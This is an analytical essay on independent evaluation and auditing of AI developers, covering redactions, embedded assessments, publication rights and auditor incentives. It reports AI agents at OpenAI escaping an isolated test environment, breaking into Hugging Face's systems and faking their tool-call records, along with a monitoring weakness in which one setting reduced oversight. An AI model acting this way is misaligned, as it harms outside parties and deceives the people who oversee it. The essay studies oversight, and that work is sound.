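The difference between the public and private versions was easier to see in November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their accounts of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. The public report described the acceleration as significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but it concealed how close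 that estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was.

By then METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It needed that right for a longer assessment it published the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, along with a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

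### Testing without an agreement

Researchers who have no agreement with a developer can still open an ordinary account and test its released models. They don't need approval to publish, but they must accept the terms of service, which may restrict benchmarking. Even where benchmarking is allowed, safety tests can be mistaken for misuse, because a researcher trying to get weapon instructions from a chatbot sends much the same prompts as a criminal would.

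A developer can respond to published findings by closing the evaluator's account. Reid Southen, a film concept artist, used the image generator Midjourney to show that it could reproduce frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him after the first results appeared online, as he and Gary Marcus recounted in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy that year in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asking developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would commit a developer not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would also protect their accounts from suspension. The second is harder to provide, since anyone who misuses a model could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let independent bodies, such as universities,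 vet researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

Some developers have responded by paying for particular findings. In August 2024 Anthropic offered selected researchers up to $15,000 for each jailbreak that worked across many topics. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that defeated the biological safeguards of its ChatGPT agent, but participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Such programmes protect the people the developer admits, for the kind of flaw it wants reported, but do little for someone in Southen's position. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research that developers can choose to adopt.

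A safe harbour would leave evaluators with only the access that customers have, so they would not get unreleased models, versions without safeguards or answers to a questionnaire. Their independent tests would still provide a useful comparison with the reports that developers review, because evaluators could publish results a developer disliked.

### Whether evaluators should accept the terms

Evaluators who accept these agreements argue that the agreements let them learn things they otherwise could not. METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for confidential details. It also wants to develop methods of outside evaluation now rather than wait for a formal oversight system. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends the agreements from the developer's side, arguing that some safety evidence would help malicious actors or competitors. The company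 therefore shows this evidence to evaluators and lets them publish their reasoning and conclusions.

The reviews support this argument. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of the model's training. An earlier draft of METR's pilot review listed 23 issues and the published version listed 12, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the original 23. METR also published severe criticism in October 2026 under an agreement that let Anthropic veto it.

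Critics reply that a developer can use an evaluator's reputation without giving up any control. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them, and argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. The essay responds to Anthropic's plan to place METR staff inside the company, but its objection about personal ties also applies to earlier reviews.

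Readers cannot tell from METR's published record whether the terms have influenced it. A report that a developer had blocked would not appear on METR's list. An evaluator who hopes for another invitation could also soften a draft before the developer sees it, and readers could not detect this from a statement that the developer redacted nothing. The bluntness of the May and October reviews is some evidence against such softening at METR, but little evidence about evaluators who publish less. METR and its critics agree on more than the dispute suggests, since METR itself said in a footnote that its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation did not amount to robust oversight. People who see only a favourable summary in a system card may never read that footnote.

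Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists could then judge the evidence themselves, and that developers would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Readers would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but would not have to share its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

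Six weeks later, Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Outside scientists could have helped most with this evidence, but METR was not allowed to show it to them.

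## Evaluators working inside the company

Because METR staff had been working inside Anthropic, they saw the evidence that the company later redacted. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

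In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually on its premises. Inspectors have long worked on site in nuclear plants, banks, meat plants and drug factories, but AI developers began admitting such evaluators only in 2026. Charnock and colleagues recount that in March of that year, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. Among other flaws, the employee found that changing a single setting made the monitors much less likely to check an agent's activity.

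### What evaluators can learn on site

Charnock and colleagues focus on the risks of a developer's own use of its models. Companies let AI agents write code, run experiments and help train other models. These agents can reach sensitive systems and may have fewer guardrails than a public product. An evaluator who tests the model through an API cannot see what the agents are allowed to do or whether anyone would notice if they went beyond it.

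The figures a company reports can also leave out the activity that matters most. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. In July 2026, however, OpenAI models in an internal hacking test escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the break-in because the monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on such tests. An evaluator given only the percentage would have had no particular reason to ask about hacking tests, but one inside the company could have asked which activity was exempt, or run a harmless task to see whether the monitors covered it.

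A developer could instead build a copy of its systems for remote evaluators, but the evaluators would have to trust that the copy matched the original, which changes constantly as staff retrain models and give agents new tools. On site, evaluators can question the engineers who built a system, follow up odd answers more easily, and compare the company's documents with what they observe. Working on site is also somewhat more secure for the developer, because nobody has to send access keys over the internet.

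The evidence for these benefits is still thin because it comes mainly from a few short engagements. Access also does not guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatability is a particular problem because other researchers cannot rerun a test done on a company's live systems.

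### Seven questions to settle in advance

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should answer before work starts:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as staff who do similar work |
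| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; a flexible period; continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses; periodically; after an event; unannounced | A continuous presence, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights; information security; evaluator independence; legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand |
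| What does the public learn? | Nothing; that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody formally; a senior employee; an independent body such as the board; a government body | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and in time a government body |

Evaluators would check whether monitors cover risky activity, recognise harm, and alert someone in time. METR found that monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could read an agent's reasoning, compared with 52% when they could not. Detection doesn't help if a later filter discards the warning, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the later stages of its own process, where flagged activity is summarised and reviewed by humans.

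Evaluators could test security controls by telling a capable model to try to escape from a sandbox the company actually uses, then measuring how long a successful escape goes unnoticed. They could also check whether an agent can obtain passwords, data or computing power that its task does not require. In alignment tests, they would look for deception and cheating throughout a model's life, including during training.

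Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously because monitoring systems change so often that findings soon go out of date. Continuous presence also makes it harder to mislead evaluators. A developer that knows when a six-week visit begins can hide problems beforehand, but it would struggle to keep them hidden from evaluators who are always there. Where continuous access is not yet possible, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic reviews of flexible length as a stopgap.

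### Refusals, redactions and escalation

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Evaluators then don't have to list every document and system they might need. They can also check whether their access is equal by asking the company's own risk team what it can open. But if management withholds information from that team, the evaluators won't get it either.

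If evaluators ask for something more, the developer should either provide it or tell them its specific reason for refusing. The developer would still make the decision. Kalkar and colleagues' arbitration authority, which could overrule a developer, would be a stronger remedy.

The developer would receive the report before publication and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. It could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to the conclusions.

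Charnock and colleagues also suggest exit clauses, which conflict with this. The clauses are meant to reassure developers worried about their reputation by letting them withdraw from an evaluation before the findings come out. A developer that could withdraw after reading a draft could effectively veto the report. An exit clause would be safer if it stopped further work but left the evaluator free to publish what it had already found.

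The developer would name a senior employee formally accountable for responding to the findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to an oversight body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would then publish a list of the recommendations it meant to adopt and report on its progress. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government body to handle particularly serious problems that the company's own bodies had failed to address.

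Developers also have a legal reason to hesitate, because an evaluator's notes could end up in court. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a forensic report that its security consultant had written. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by keeping evaluators out, which gives them an advantage over companies that admit them. A legal duty on all leading developers to admit evaluators would remove that advantage.

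### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that evaluators working on site can still miss a lot. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at OpenAI's offices to find out what the agents had done. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six.

OpenAI let the investigators read transcripts of the agents' work. The investigators reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. This was too much to read by hand, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The AI-assisted work cost about $400,000 in API credits. The investigators could also ask OpenAI how it had put the datasets together, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when they found gaps in the first.

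Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood could not query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure. The first restriction made it hard to establish why the agents had acted as they did, because a transcript records what a model did and wrote on one occasion. To test an explanation, an investigator would run the model again in the same situation with one thing changed, such as the instructions or how the test was scored, and see whether it still broke out.

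The lack of infrastructure data mattered because the transcripts were incomplete and partly false. About 10% of agent activity was missing, since some sessions had ended early and some of the agents' computing environments had been reset. If a certain behaviour appeared in 30% of the recorded activity, for instance, its share of all activity could be anything from

0.9 × 30% = 27% to 0.9 × 30% + 10% = 37%

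That uncertainty is tolerable for a common behaviour, but a behaviour that never appeared in the transcripts could still have made up as much as a tenth of all activity. More analysis of the same transcripts would not narrow the range.

The agents had also learned to fake the record of their tool calls (the commands they send to other software), so the commands and results in the transcript did not match what the agent had done. The investigators found such techniques in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. OpenAI's infrastructure data would have been the obvious source to check the transcripts against.

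OpenAI could not have filled some of these gaps, because the records no longer existed, but it did decide what the investigators could query and open. The investigation responded to one incident and examined only a narrow part of what OpenAI's agents do, so the public could not learn from it how well the company supervises the rest.

### The argument over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He also wanted them to be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors employee-level access on 12 September.

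The AI Evaluator Forum endorsed embedded assessments and set out minimum conditions for making them credible. It also publishes AEF-1, a standard that evaluators can use to document the conditions they worked under. This helps readers compare evaluations, but it cannot force a developer to offer better terms unless evaluators are willing to turn down work that falls short of the standard.

OpenAI published principles for assessors the same month. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they included giving the company time to fix problems before an evaluator published them. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay so that criminals cannot exploit a flaw before the company repairs it. The same reasoning applies to a hole in an AI company's monitoring, but not to a general conclusion that the company's safety evidence is weak, because nobody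 can exploit such a conclusion.

Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take trade secrets to rivals. The parties had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

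Another source told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can also be the information an evaluator needs to judge risk. In its autumn assessment, for example, METR was trying to estimate how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, which is hard to do or explain without details of computing power and training. Anthropic lists such details among the information it considers commercially sensitive. A rule that protects "trade secrets" but leaves "safety findings" unrestricted therefore doesn't settle much, since the same number can be both.

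The companies' positions had begun to change before the story appeared. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved beyond that position. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

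Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It said it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. This confirms part of the unnamed sources' account. New firms may well make more mistakes, but Anthropic could correct those by checking facts, without the power to approve the whole report. The rule also makes an evaluator's freedom depend on its history with the company it is evaluating.

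### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms two days after the Reuters story, and OpenAI followed a month later. By then, both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

| | Anthropic, 15 October 2026 | OpenAI, 16 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is admitted | Six METR employees | Staff of Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
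| Scope | Risk assessment, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | A separate task for each organisation, mainly on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |
| Veto | None over METR's reports | None over whole reports, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and Apollo Research and Transluce can explain how these affected their conclusions |
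| Delay | METR published its autumn assessment a week after the work ended | OpenAI can ask for time before publication |
| Other evaluators | Less access and more limited rights to publish | Terms differ between the four organisations |

METR's team at Anthropic has company computers, a workspace and almost the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). This is close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face.

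How much Anthropic may redact is less clear. EconoTimes reports that it can remove certain sensitive findings. METR describes a much wider right, saying that Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information for its autumn assessment. That work began two months before the October announcement, so METR may have done some of it under older terms. If the wider right still applies, Anthropic could redact nonpublic evidence for METR's conclusions, even though it cannot veto the conclusions themselves.

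OpenAI gave each of its four evaluators a specific job. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

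The nonprofit Transluce's job is to check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff have access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI employees can otherwise use. They can see the models' raw reasoning text, many transcripts from past training and tests, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI decides on any request for further access. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

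Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer give the evaluator its reasons for refusing a request. One of Transluce's terms goes further and lets it tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then judge whether a gap in the report matters, and OpenAI has some incentive not to refuse without a good reason.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than Altman promised on 12 September. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may well satisfy the White House Accord, which OpenAI cited when it announced the programme. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that many AI safety researchers also found the programme far more limited than Altman's promise.

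The criticism is fair for Transluce, which accepts it, but the four arrangements differ too much for a single verdict. METR can choose its own searches and experiments on a major training run, which is quite valuable even if it cannot look elsewhere. Goodfire's work is the hardest to count as oversight, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

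OpenAI calls this a first phase. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

### What evaluators can take out

An evaluator inside the company sees material that the company would never have given to outsiders. The company has less chance to filter what the evaluator learns, but it still chooses whom to let in. OpenAI, for instance, must approve each Transluce employee and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Countries likewise must consent to individual nuclear inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. But those inspectors come from an international agency, whereas AI companies also choose which organisation does the inspecting.

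Some measures meant to prevent leaks would weaken the evaluations. Engineers may be less frank with an evaluator if a colleague sits in. A ban on working at two companies at once would be difficult in a field with so few qualified evaluators, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR could probably comply by sending different people to each company, but then nobody would see both companies' systems and be able to compare them. A waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with a competitor seems less harmful, since it protects secrets without limiting what the evaluator sees. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised.

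Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell on-site evaluators things they would not put in writing, perhaps including worries they have not raised with management. Such openness is one of the main attractions of being on site. At OpenAI, however, Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it in such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

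If an engineer mentioned over lunch that the team had skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, Apollo could check the records and publish what it found there. If the records were unclear, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not publish the engineer's account. The rule is sensible in that engineers can be wrong about work they only heard about, but Apollo could address this by reporting the account as unconfirmed. The rule gives OpenAI the most control over claims that rest only on its employees' word.

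Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the evaluator's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. This right keeps readers from mistaking a restricted report for a complete one, but it does not give them the missing evidence. METR's autumn assessment shows how much can be missing even when an evaluator uses such a right fully.

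Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

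Readers can examine the benchmark calculation and prefer 1.4 to 1.9, but they cannot examine most of the evidence that METR found more informative. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR's access gave the public a second opinion from people who saw the data, though the public has to take much of it on trust. Without that access, the public would have had to rely on Anthropic's own account of its progress.

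OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models could keep even more information out of public reports. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators on site largely because of the risks from models that companies use internally. Transluce will be able to test at least one such model, but its public report can cover only released ones. If the internal model deceived its testers and the released models did not, Transluce would have to leave its most worrying result out of the public report.

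Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see all of them. The committee can also hear disputes about access and redactions if talks with OpenAI's staff and executives fail. Charnock and colleagues propose that the worst unresolved cases eventually go to a government body as well, but the escalation route Transluce describes ends with the committee.

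## Who chooses and pays the auditor

OpenAI and Anthropic picked the evaluators they admitted in autumn 2026 and will decide which to invite back. Even an evaluator with full access has a reason to soften its findings, because it might not be invited back after a harsh report. The pressure is greater if the evaluator also relies on the developer for fees, computing power or future jobs for its staff.

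A simple model shows how the incentive works. Suppose that a critical report lowers an auditor's chance of further work by r, and that this work is worth V. Suppose too that a softened report comes to light with probability q and then costs the auditor D in penalties and lost reputation. An auditor that cares only about money gains from softening when

r × V > q × D

If future work from a client is worth $1 million to an auditor, and a critical report lowers the chance of getting it by 50 percentage points, an honest critical report costs the auditor $500,000 on average. If a softened report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $2 million, softening costs only $100,000 on average. A regulator can take the choice of auditor away from the client, so that a critical report no longer reduces the auditor's chance of future work, or check the auditor's work more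 often, which raises the chance of exposure.

The problem can arise even when auditors aren't this calculating. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Bazerman and colleagues suggesting that auditors deeply involved with their clients find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. It also cites Strobl and Xia, who compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

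Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which someone other than the audited firm hired the auditor, so they set one up.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the western Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for plants that could cause heavy pollution. Each plant hired an auditor, who had to measure its emissions in three seasons and report to the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

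The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. From 2009, 240 plants continued under the old rules. For the other 233, which the researchers had picked at random, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
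- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and measured pollution in both groups:

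| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors had clustered their readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For soot and other particles, auditors reported 73% of plants as emitting between 75% and 100% of the limit. Back-checks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

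Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the new rules simply attracted more honest auditors. It also suggests that changing incentives can overcome much of the bias that Bazerman and colleagues describe. But the new rules did not end false reporting. Auditors working under them still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

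About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

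Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they found it at less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not separate the effects of each one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay alone would have left plants free to shop for a lenient auditor, and random assignment without back-checks would have made it easier for plants to bribe their assigned auditors. They roughly estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

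Gujarat later adopted part of the design. According to 3ie, which funded the research, the state's revised audit scheme of January 2015 cited the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the scheme requires random assignment.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers also choose who examines them, so the same basic conflict arises. But METR takes no payment from developers, so for METR, V is mostly the value of continued access. Certification and rotation may not be enough to resolve the conflict. Gujarat's old rules required both, and auditors still filed false reports because plants chose their auditors and hardly anyone checked the readings.

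Back-checks would be harder to copy for AI models. A second laboratory can repeat a measurement of the same chimney, but no instrument can measure the risk that a model will deceive its developer. A second team could rerun tests on a saved version of the model or reread a random sample of transcripts. These checks would catch invented results and careless work, but two honest teams might still reach very different conclusions, for example by counting a model's cheating differently. If evaluators' pay depended on agreement with a second team, they might avoid unusual methods that could find something new.

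The colleges in Gujarat were also well placed to check the auditors, because they never competed for the same audits. But few groups evaluate advanced AI models, so a checker would often be a competitor or past collaborator of the group it was checking.

Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and each visited a plant for about a day per season. An AI evaluator may need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complex clients for more than a year. Auditors would then have to learn new systems less often, but they and their clients would have more time to grow close.

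Finally, plants in Gujarat had to submit an audit or risk closure, and the regulator acted on the worst readings, whereas most outside evaluation of AI models is still voluntary. An honest evaluator's report may embarrass a developer, but if no regulator acts on it, there is less reason to expect the improvement that Duflo and colleagues saw in the dirtiest plants.

### Bank examiners who stay on site

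US banks do not choose their government examiners, so bank supervision offers some evidence on how closeness to a company affects an overseer who doesn't depend on it for the next contract. Regulators began stationing examiners inside the largest banks to observe day-to-day processes, according to Banking Exchange's *Beneath the resident examiner shift*.

A small team, mostly current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, studied the arrangement for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2013), which supervises national banks. Examiners on site had easier access to managers and information systems, but some had stayed at one bank for many years. The team warned that such examiners could become stale and too familiar with middle managers, and that without other banks to compare, they might assume weak controls were adequate. It recommended moving most resident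 examiners into shared OCC offices and rotating all examination staff. The team relied on documents and on interviews over little more than a week, and did not measure whether long-serving examiners were more lenient.

The OCC planned to move hundreds of examiners out of the banks, but Joseph Otting, a former banker, dropped the plan in his second week as head of the agency. American Banker's *New OCC head scraps plan to move big-bank examiners off-site* quotes Otting's predecessor, who had already paused the plan and did not believe that working on site led to capture. As a lawyer for banks, the predecessor had found the examiners' area "entirely sacred space" and recalled, "You weren't allowed to eat lunch with them." A confidential study commissioned by the New York Fed in 2009, by contrast, described examiners as relying on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs.

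In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) measured how on-site work affects examiners' ratings. They analysed 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. A statistical model predicted each rating, from 1 (strong) to 5 (unsatisfactory), using the bank's accounts, its previous rating and, where available, market data. If the model predicted a 2 and the examiner gave a 3, the rating differed from the prediction by one grade.

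Ratings deviated by 0.219 grades on average, in either direction. The deviation was 0.027 grades larger when examiners worked on site than remotely. It was 0.033 grades smaller when their office was more than 50 miles from the bank than when it was within 25 miles. On-site work mattered mainly at privately held banks, where outsiders have less information.

Beyhaghi and colleagues conclude that examiners learn things in person that the accounts do not show. That is plausible, but an examiner who had grown too friendly with a bank would also give ratings that differ from the model's prediction. Unexpectedly lenient ratings tended to precede a small rise in bad loans, which suggests that some of the leniency was misplaced. The study is only indirect evidence about AI evaluators based at a developer, because it compares on-site with remote examinations rather than resident examiners with visiting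 ones.

It also found that if an examiner had rated other banks one grade more harshly than predicted, the examiner's next rating tended to be about a quarter of a grade harsher too. The Federal Reserve assigned examiners mostly by availability, and tougher examiners did not seem to get weaker banks. An AI developer that chooses its own evaluator could instead look at evaluators' past reports and invite the most lenient evaluator. The published reports would then be too favourable even if every evaluator wrote what it believed.

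Bank regulators mostly rely on rotation to limit capture. GAO, the watchdog that audits US agencies for Congress, reported that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) listed rotating its lead examiners as one of 11 measures against capture. In 2026 GAO urged the FDIC to rotate certain case managers as well, according to Starling Insights' *US GAO Urges FDIC to Rotate Case Manager Examiners* (2026). But GAO criticised the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for judging its risk of capture only by media coverage and how often examiners rotated. GAO wanted the OCC to also consider factors such as how many staff moved to and from the banking industry.

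### Proposed rules for AI auditors

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) addresses the position of outside auditors. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the earlier paper showed that access to models, legal protection and institutional legitimacy affect who can carry out audits that matter, and that some auditors have far more of these than others.

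Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a fuller system in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a minimum for the most capable AI systems generally. They want the leading developers to soon reach AAL-2, which requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's own statements, and an assessment of the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to change the result.

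They also propose rules to protect auditors' independence:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard contract terms would prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.
- People moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait for a set period.
- A nonprofit would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Its model is the board that oversees US financial auditors.

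Disclosure is probably the weakest of these. Everyone involved in Gujarat's audits knew who paid the auditors, and the reports were still unreliable. Standard terms would stop a company from bargaining for control over a report, but it could still pick the auditor it expected to be most lenient. The oversight body could do more if it repeated some of the auditors' work, as the colleges did in Gujarat, instead of only checking their qualifications and paperwork.

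Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. One option, based on Gujarat's central pool, is to charge every large developer a levy and have an independent body assign and pay the auditors. Developers would still fund the audits, but none could withhold a fee from an auditor whose findings it disliked. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so they have practical experience of the problem but also a stake in how regulators solve it.

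### Control over tests and computers

Adan and colleagues look at a less obvious form of dependence. They distinguish between authority over the design of an evaluation, such as what to test and how to score it, and authority over the infrastructure, meaning the computers, data, funding and model access it needs. They applied this distinction to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Five of them show the range:

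| Project | Who designed it | Who controlled the infrastructure | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI's study of speech recognition | African team | African team, with a foundation grant | High |
| SAfriSenti, on detecting sentiment in text | African team | African team, using its institution's hardware and paid cloud services | High |
| Lelapa AI's tests of its own language model | African team | Shared, with free Microsoft credits | Partial |
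| AfroBench, covering 64 African languages | African team | Outside providers | Partial |
| Kenya's part in an international test of AI agents | Shared | Outside institutes | Minimal |

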